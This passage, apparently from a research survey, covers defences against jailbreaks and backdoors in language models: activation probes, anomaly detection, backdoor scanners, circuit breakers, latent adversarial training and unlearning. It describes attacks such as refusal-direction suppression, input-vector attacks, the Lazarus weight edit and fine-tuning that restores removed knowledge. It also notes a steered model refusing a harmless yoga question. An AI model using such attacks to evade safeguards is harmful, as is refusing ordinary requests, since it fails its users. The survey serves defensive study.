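apart from whether the program finishes at all. The program that runs the agents is the same one that the proof covers, so there is no gap between the theorem and the software.

These proofs hold whichever language model is used, because they do not describe the model itself. They therefore apply even to models too large for their weights to be verified, and they hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But because they do not cover the model's behaviour, a hidden instruction can still make the second model give a false summary, which the user may act on. The guarantee also excludes jailbreaks, because CaMeL trusts the user.

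It also trusts the model that writes the program. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned responded to a company name in an ordinary file path, and a user's own request could easily contain such a path. If that model had a similar backdoor, it could write the attacker's command into the program from the start, and only a policy that happened to forbid that command would block it.

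## Detecting an attack from a model's activations and weights

Systems such as CaMeL do not address jailbreaks or backdoors in the planning model, and filters that check only text have mostly failed against adaptive attacks. Internal-level defences instead read or change a model's activations or weights. Developers can use them to monitor a model while it runs or inspect a downloaded model before running it.

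### The argument and its assumptions

An attacker can word a harmful request in practically unlimited ways, and any filter is trained on only some of them. But every successful wording has to make the same network start helping. If the network represents a request for a weapon in much the same way whether it arrives in plain English, in Base64 or as part of a story, a detector that reads this representation could catch wordings nobody has tried. It would also avoid the weakness that Wei and colleagues pointed out in small filters, because the large model has already decoded the request.

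If a backdoor trigger changes a model's next-token probabilities, it must also change the model's last activations, because the probabilities depend only on those activations and on weights that stay fixed.

A trigger that changes a model's output must also change its activations, but detecting a change isn't enough, because almost any change to a prompt changes the activations. A useful detector has to recognise the effect of a trigger it hasn't seen and distinguish it from ordinary changes of subject or style. This assumes that such a distinction can be made and that the attacker can't hide the effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al.) shows that for some simple networks, even full access to the weights isn't enough to detect a backdoor.

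Experiments support the assumptions only in part. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but many of these played little part in causing the switch. Features from the individual components of a layer detected the trigger well, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch and turning them on rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave more control over the switch. A detector may therefore be detecting a side effect of the trigger, which an attacker could perhaps remove without disabling the backdoor.

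*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that switch off refusals. It found that harmful prompts with the trigger produced activations close to those of harmless prompts and clearly separate from those of the same prompts without the trigger. A detector trained to recognise harmful requests from their activations could therefore miss the ones that the backdoor lets through.

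### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of what the model is processing. The simplest kind is linear. It takes the activations h₁, …, h_d at one layer and one token, usually a few thousand numbers, and computes the weighted sum

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

If s is above a threshold t, the probe raises an alarm.

To train a probe, a developer runs the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless and records the activations, leaving the model's own weights fixed. Logistic regression then turns the probe's score, s, into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the probe's weights to lower the penalty, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A quicker method subtracts the average activations of the harmless examples from those of the harmful ones and uses the differences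 as the weights. With either method, running the probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

A higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The table shows the results for a million prompts, including 100 attacks. It assumes that the scores of harmless prompts and attacks follow bell curves of the same width, with the attack curve centred 3.3 standard deviations higher.

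| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | about 50,000 |
| 1% | 83% | 83 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | about 1,000 |

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For these two curves it is 99%. Even so, a detector set to flag only one in a thousand harmless prompts would miss 42% of the attacks.

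### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) tested linear probes on the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. The researchers recorded a model's activations on a generic question, whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They used the difference as the probe's weights, so they needed no examples of the planted behaviour. The probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, and they worked across several base models and triggers.

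This is good evidence that a detector can sometimes work without knowledge of the trigger. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect. Training taught the models to behave in two sharply different ways, which could make the difference far more prominent inside the network than in a model that became dangerous some other way. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also raises the possibility that such test models are too simple.

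The probe also reacts only after the trigger appears. That may be soon enough to stop an agent from issuing a command, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to download the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats detecting misbehaviour as it happens and finding the trigger as separate problems.

### Detecting jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the researchers at least have plenty of examples to train on. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreaks and harmless prompts in eight open models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama and Mistral, and one model, Mamba, that isn't a transformer. For each layer they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional array X, where X_ijk is the k-th activation at token j of prompt i. They then approximated the array as a sum of R simple patterns:

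X_ijk ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ(i) · bᵣ(j) · cᵣ(k).

Here aᵣ(i) measures how strongly pattern r appears in prompt i, bᵣ describes where in the text the pattern appears, and cᵣ describes which activations it appears in. This reduces many thousands of numbers per prompt to R numbers, which a small classifier can use. The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate groups, and the separation was stronger at some layers than at others.

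A layer where they differ isn't necessarily one that makes the jailbreak work, as Kadali and Papalexakis point out. So they also skipped the layers with the strongest jailbreak signals while the model was running. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, so that they could tell whether the method or the model's own training had stopped an attack. But such a model has few refusals left for a jailbreak to overcome, so the experiment is better evidence about how the model produces harmful answers than about how jailbreaks get past safety training. The method also disturbed 6% of harmless prompts, which would be far too many for a commercial product.

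Harmless questions that sound dangerous are a common source of false alarms, such as a shopkeeper asking about popular methods of shoplifting or someone asking how to bake a bomb-shaped cake. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that tries to distinguish such questions from jailbreaks by tracking a prompt's activations across the model's layers instead of examining a single layer. In the early layers, a jailbreak's activations tend to resemble those of openly harmful requests. In later layers they move towards those of harmless prompts, and the model complies. An ordinary prompt's activations stay close to those of harmless prompts throughout.

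MTK compares each new prompt with a fixed reference collection and records how its nearest harmless neighbours rank at each layer. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks. Prompts that trigger refusal-disabling backdoors also come to look harmless inside the model, which makes them hard to detect. MTK avoids part of this difficulty by tracking that change from layer to layer, but nobody has shown that it catches these backdoors.

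On Llama-2-7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Its average AUROC over ten kinds of attack on the same model was 94%. If the scores followed bell curves like those in the example, an AUROC of 94% would mean detecting only about 71% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the 95% detection rate probably doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, a far larger share than in real traffic, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give a busy service more false alarms than it could handle.

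Attackers have defeated some activation monitors by optimising their prompts against them, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed with earlier detectors. MTK still caught 85% of the jailbreaks in an adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B. But its developers designed that attack, and the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested had also performed better in their developers' tests. Even at an 85% detection rate, an attacker with ten tries would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one past the detector, assuming the attempts were independent and would all otherwise succeed. These methods therefore add evidence about what a model is doing, but they can't guarantee how it will behave.

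A detector that reads activations may still make a working adversarial prompt harder to find, because the prompt has to both produce a useful harmful answer and keep the activations in a region that the detector accepts. The added difficulty depends on the detector and on how much the attacker can see, and a developer can only find out how large it is by having people attack the detector.

### Probes in commercial models

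Two companies have put probes into products. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use them to save money as well as to detect attacks. A cheap first stage checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

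c₁ + e · c₂.

For example, a first stage that uses 0.5% as much compute as the second and passes on 2% of exchanges brings the average down to 2.5% of c₂. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of that size compared with a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. They also combine probes with a separate text classifier, so that an attacker has to fool two detectors that use different information.

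Anthropic reports that this system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million, some of which may have been real attacks. The 5% false-alarm rate common in research papers would produce 50,000 false alarms per million requests. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the developer has to set the first stage's threshold low and accept many false alarms. The second stage can correct these before a user notices.

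A probe that works in the laboratory may fail in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs did badly when the inputs were much longer than the training examples. One reason is that a probe scores every token, and averaging the scores can hide a short harmful passage. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 99,900 tokens in a document score 0, the average is only 0.01. Taking the highest score instead keeps the 10, but then a single misjudged token can cause a false alarm.

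Kramár and colleagues designed new probes to handle long inputs, including one that uses the highest scores. They found that for the new designs to work well, the training data also had to cover different kinds of conversation. Combining a probe with a language model instructed to look for misuse gave the best accuracy for the computation used. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini. These results, like Anthropic's, come from a company testing its own product, and both systems are designed to detect only a few kinds of misuse.

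### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

Someone who trains a probe needs some idea of what to look for, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour. It flags an output if the model seems to have produced it by an unusual internal process, though the output itself may look ordinary. This would suit a developer who suspects a backdoor but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour.

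A simple version records the activations on many trusted inputs and computes their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new input with activations h, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The detector raises an alarm if D² is large. Because Σ⁻¹ divides by the usual variation, the detector can detect unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own. For example, two activations might each range from −2 to 2 and almost always rise and fall together. A value of 1 for both would then be normal, but 1 for the first and −1 for the second would be a strong anomaly.

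Experimental results are mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt names a character called Alice and to make systematic errors when it names Bob. The detectors had to flag the unreliable cases without being told what distinguished them. Some did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that mechanistic anomaly detection may be useful where mistakes have minor consequences, but must improve before anyone relies on it where the consequences are serious.

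A basic difficulty behind these results is that harmless prompts can be unusual too, so a detector trained on English conversations may raise an alarm at the first question in Portuguese. Some attacks may also combine ordinary activations, as in the logical formula that Christiano and colleagues constructed. MTK belongs to the same family of detectors because it learns only from harmless prompts, and its better results may be due to its narrower task.

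### Scanning a model before using it

A company that downloads an open model wants to find any backdoor before the trigger appears in an input. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft to do this. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it runs the model without training anything.

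The scanner relies on a tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. If it gives a model nothing except the special marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model invents a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of the poisoned examples, trigger included. In 12 backdoored versions of a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones. The search then goes as follows:

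1. The scanner collects outputs from the model under 510 different settings for drawing tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings of characters that keep recurring, a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts and runs the model again.
4. It ranks the candidates by how far they change the model's behaviour in the ways a trigger does.

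Three signs go into the ranking. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt largely ignored the trigger in front of them, as if the network were processing the two separately. If a candidate has X tokens, the whole input has N, and A_ij is the average attention from token i to token j, the scanner computes

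1/((N − X)X) × Σ A_ij, summed over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j,

and treats a low value as suspicious. The second sign is a fall in entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely and close to zero when a planted sentence is all but certain. The third is a large difference between the outputs with and without the candidate.

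The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to approximate versions of it. In the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The backdoor in Phi-4-mini required a closer match.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For the backdoor that inserts flaws into code, it recovered a working trigger in most of six models. These results are impressive for a method that starts with no information about the attack, but 13 clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. Even with a true rate of 21%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 randomly chosen clean models.

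The scanner may also miss backdoors that don't leave the expected signs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoors with fixed responses are the easiest to find. A trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase is harder to find because there may be no recurring string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one text, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This tested the idea that models leak their poisoned training data, not the whole scanner. The length trigger in MetaBackdoor would presumably be even harder to find, since it doesn't depend on the words.

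An attacker can also train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which makes a tester's approximate guesses less useful. Souly and colleagues largely did this, whether by accident or through the design of their data. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied topic-like triggers. They already knew the planted action and searched the model's activations for the circumstances that would cause it. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

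### Lazarus and the original weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. An attacker who can alter the stored weights directly may leave the model no such examples to leak. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated such an attack, called Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. Changing fewer than ten dormant neurons, which have little effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, was enough to make an agent issue the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft has not seen the technique used in a real attack. The attacker would need write access to the weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide.

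The researchers then tested whether anyone could find the changes without the original weights to compare against. They used 114 altered models, all variants of three open ones, and 103 unaltered public models. Two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, acted as auditors. Each auditor received one model at a time, could inspect its weights and run it for up to two hours, and had to label it tampered, clean or undetermined.

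| Auditor | Actual state of the model | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Altered | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unaltered | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Altered | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unaltered | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors were usually right when they reported a backdoor, but the lack of a report was much weaker evidence that a model was clean. Opus 5.5 declared 143 models clean, of which 47 had a backdoor, and Astra never declared a model clean.

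The researchers also built a simple detector that measures five properties of the weights, and trained it on part of the collection. On the rest, it caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unaltered ones. At these rates, if one in every 1,000 models in a public repository were altered, the detector would raise about 97 false alarms for each altered model. Three of the five properties were based on knowledge of how Lazarus works. With only the other two, the detector caught the same 32 models but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 unaltered ones.

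*Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that the altered models in the test all came from the same family of edits as those used for training. It also measured the attack on recorded tasks rather than on agents acting freely, so neither the danger nor the defence has been fully tested. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* objects that catching experimental changes does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

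Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison is simplest when the two files should be identical. The developer can then publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, as the publishers of some image datasets do, and users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. This check doesn't depend on recognising a backdoor, so an attacker can't get round it by hiding the change better.

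Legitimate fine-tuning makes the comparison harder to interpret because it changes many weights. Microsoft advises looking at how the differences are distributed. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the network, while implanting neurons involves large changes to a few groups of weights. This method again relies on a judgement about what tampering looks like, and an attacker might learn to spread the changes out.

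A comparison also requires a trustworthy original. If a backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, the original would contain it too, so the comparison would not reveal it. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends that developers sign their models cryptographically and record each later round of training. But a signature only identifies the signer and shows that nobody has changed the file since, so a developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages could still sign a model containing a backdoor.

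## Changing a model's internals to make harmful behaviour harder to reach

A detector leaves the model unchanged, so an attack that gets past it still produces the harmful answer. Some researchers therefore try to change the network itself. Experiments on how chat models refuse show why ordinary safety training may be too superficial. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depended largely on one direction in the activations of each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which had 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

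### A thin layer of refusal

This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, calculated in the same way as the weights of the simplest linear probes. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed it in running models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities and required no further training or examples of harmful answers.

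Safety training therefore seems to leave the ability to write a harmful answer mostly intact and to add a signal that keeps the model from using it. This fits with refusal depending on the first few tokens of the answer. It also helps explain some jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes weaken the same signal, so an attacker can interfere with it without changing the weights.

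"One direction" is a simplification, though. Suppressing the direction made Llama-2-7B comply with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. In Qwen models the system prompt made little difference. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two further complications from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

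*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's ability. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, but pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Parts of the refusal mechanism also remained after the researchers removed a direction. Refusal is therefore more complicated than it first appeared, but none of this work suggests that safety training removes a model's ability to produce harmful output.

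### Circuit breakers

If a model can still produce harmful text, a developer can try to disrupt the activations that produce it instead of adding more refusals. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this. Like activation monitoring, the method assumes that every successful prompt has to lead the model into similar internal states.

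The training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself on two collections of text, one harmful and one harmless. Let h₀(x) be the frozen copy's activations on a text x at certain layers, and h(x) those of the model in training. The loss is

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h₀(x_harmful), h(x_harmful))) + c₂ · ‖h₀(x_harmless) − h(x_harmless)‖.

Since the model starts out identical to its copy, the cosine starts at 1, and training lowers it to 0, where the activations on harmful text are at right angles to what they used to be. The maximum with zero stops the training from pushing any further. The second term is the distance that the activations on harmless text have moved, which training tries to keep small. At step t out of T, the two coefficients are

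c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = α · t/2T,

where α is a constant. The training therefore begins with disruption alone and ends with equal weight on both aims. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its later layers receive activations they can't use, and the answer tends to fall apart.

Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers, because a harmful request usually triggers activations that lead a chat model to refuse, and those are the wrong ones to disrupt. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the harmless examples to preserve the model's existing refusal training.

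The table shows the share of HarmBench requests with which two models complied before and after this training.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
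| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The training hadn't used any of these attacks. A version of Mistral trained by other researchers specifically against Greedy Coordinate Gradient did slightly better on that attack (7.8%) but much worse on average (31.7%). The row for prefilled answers is the most interesting, because circuit breakers, unlike ordinary refusal training, don't depend on how the answer begins.

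The protection hardly reduced Llama 3's ordinary abilities. Its conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. But it refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. The protection worked best against the kinds of harm that appeared in training. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, the models trained on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, were less well protected against the other categories than those trained on a broad one.

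A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack on the input vectors with a few changes and succeeded on 100% of requests with both models. This attack directly adjusts the numbers into which the model first converts each token, instead of choosing words, so the attacker needs the weights. A different optimiser and a more sensible starting point raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% for one model and from 9.6% to 51.7% for the other. Both rates reached 100% when Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers per request, taken at different stages of the attack, instead of one.

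The re-test shows that the original figures of 15.7% and 9.6% came from a badly tuned attack. Earlier work on other kinds of network had found that an attacker who can change the input vectors without limit should always succeed, so such low figures should have raised doubts about the attack. The re-test is weaker evidence about circuit breakers themselves, because the same procedure also succeeded on every request against three ordinary models, and Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong as a test of models whose weights are secret.

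Nasr and colleagues also broke circuit breakers on every request, using attacks that search for prompts, and this is the stronger evidence against the method itself. Evidently, not all harmful answers depend on the internal states that the training disrupted. A plausible explanation is that a large network can produce the same text in several ways, and training on a limited set of examples blocks only some of them. The attacks in the table did become much less effective, so the method gives some protection against an attacker who uses them unmodified.

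### Training against disturbed activations

Circuit breakers work from a fixed collection of harmful texts. Latent adversarial training searches for new weaknesses as it goes along. At each step, it looks for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and then trains the model to behave well in spite of it. ("Latent" refers to the network's internal layers.)

Let f be the early layers of the network and g the later ones, so that the output for a prompt x is g(f(x)). Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solve

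min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

θ is the model's weights, yᵢ is the right answer to prompt i, L is the usual penalty, and δᵢ is the disturbance, whose size is at most ε. The inner search looks for the most damaging disturbance, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Ordinary adversarial training has the same structure but disturbs the input instead of the activations. Disturbing activations is easier than searching through tokens because activations, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts.

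Training a model to behave well when its activations are disturbed could help against triggers that nobody has found. If a trigger moves the activations from f(x) to f(x) + δ, a model that behaves well under the disturbance δ will also behave well when the trigger appears. Finding the trigger's words could be as hard as guessing a password, but a gradient search might find δ directly.

None of this is a guarantee, because the trigger's effect may be larger than ε, or the search may find other harmful disturbances and miss the one the trigger causes. The model is also trained partly on activations that no real text can produce.

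The first experiments with a language model had mixed results. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of which made the model output a nonsensical string after a keyword, and then trained it further on 10,000 good examples without the triggers. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than disturbing the input vectors did when the examples came from one public dataset, but worse when they came from another. Under some settings, either method strengthened a backdoor, as had happened with the sleeper agents. Latent adversarial training was also sensitive to the choice of layer, and Casper and colleagues had no principled way to choose ε.

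Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got better results by giving the search a target. Instead of any damage, it looks for the disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer ỹᵢ most likely:

min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ).

The researchers disturbed four layers at once, and only at the prompt tokens. On Llama-3-8B, they combined this with refusal training and with training against disturbed input vectors. The attack success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilled answers, from 19.7% to 0.9% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and from 8.9% to 3.3% for PAIR. Refusal training alone lowered the first two rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, but raised the rate for PAIR to 14.3%. The combination lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the researchers could still find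 working jailbreaks by hand.

For backdoors, they used five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger word that switches off refusals. They trained each model with direct preference optimisation for 1,024 steps, with and without the disturbances, and never showed it the trigger during training. A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In the four models with complete scores, answers to prompts containing the trigger scored between −12.9 and −4.6 before training, between −8.7 and −1.3 after ordinary training, and between 0.0 and 2.8 after latent adversarial training.

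This is some of the best evidence that a developer can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. However, the results don't quite support Sheshadri and colleagues' stronger suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. Answers without the trigger scored around 4 in these models, so the trigger still made a difference, and in the least successful case the gap was about 4 points. All of the models had fewer than 10 billion weights. The developer also has to know roughly what the planted behaviour is, because the search has to target a harmful answer. That assumption is reasonable for a backdoor that switches off refusals, but much less so for an agent that issues one unusual command. The version without a target doesn't require this knowledge, but its results were mixed.

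### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Anyone with a model's weights can keep training it, so a safeguard in an open model also has to survive further training. Whether it does depends largely on whether the developer suppressed a behaviour or removed the knowledge it relies on.

Unlearning attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the aim of pretraining by penalising the model for predicting dangerous text well. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. Another method, RMU, resembles circuit breakers. It moves the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random vector and aims to leave its activations on other text unchanged.

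Sheshadri and colleagues tested both on Zephyr-7B, an open model, using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. Random guessing scores 25%. Gradient ascent reduced the model's score from 62.5% to 37.4%. Training the model up to 20 times on two examples of the forgotten text then brought the score back up to 63.0%. Two examples can't contain the answers to a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

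RMU resisted the same treatment somewhat better, with a score of 50.3%, or 43.0% when combined with latent adversarial training. Across this test and one on hacking, retraining on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost score without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it.

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for such attacks. The best-known version, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguard survives it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent researchers found TAR weak against fine-tuning and damaging to the model's fluency. According to its review, attackers could undo existing safeguards of this general kind, including unlearning, within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often within a few dozen.

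Newer work hasn't changed that conclusion much. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that current safeguards for open models improve safety but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. Published durability figures also depend heavily on how hard the attacker tried. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning settings can lower these figures substantially. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore combines many kinds of fine-tuning and activation attacks in a common test.

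### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version, used for the final stage of training, passed these documents to a classifier that could keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tests.

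The researchers then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, even though this was more than ten times the amount of fine-tuning that earlier safeguards had withstood. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breakers, but it didn't give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

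The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP texts and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also tried teaching the model false biology during training, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions.

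*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the medical knowledge as after RMU. Removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as RMU, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* would suggest. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as the models grew, although restoring the knowledge in larger models of both kinds took less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

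Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the missing knowledge is what slows the attacker down. The same function can have many different sets of weights, and some of them learn faster than others. Suppose that a network's output is the product of two weights, a · b. If G is the rate at which the penalty changes with the output, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes the output by approximately

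−ηG(a² + b²).

With a = b = 1, the sum in brackets is 2. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the output is the same, but the sum is about 64, so the network learns about 32 times as fast. The attention layers of a language model contain pairs of weight matrices that allow a similar rescaling, which takes almost no computation.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the published *Deep Ignorance* models, fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates and averaged three runs of each.

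| Model | Scaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Original | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage. Slowing down the unfiltered model also made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, though nobody had removed any of its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance. That seems too strong. Accuracy on new questions is the better measure of knowledge, and on those the faster filtered model was still 6 points behind the original unfiltered one. With only three runs of each, that gap could be due to chance. The test also ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 in the original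 study.

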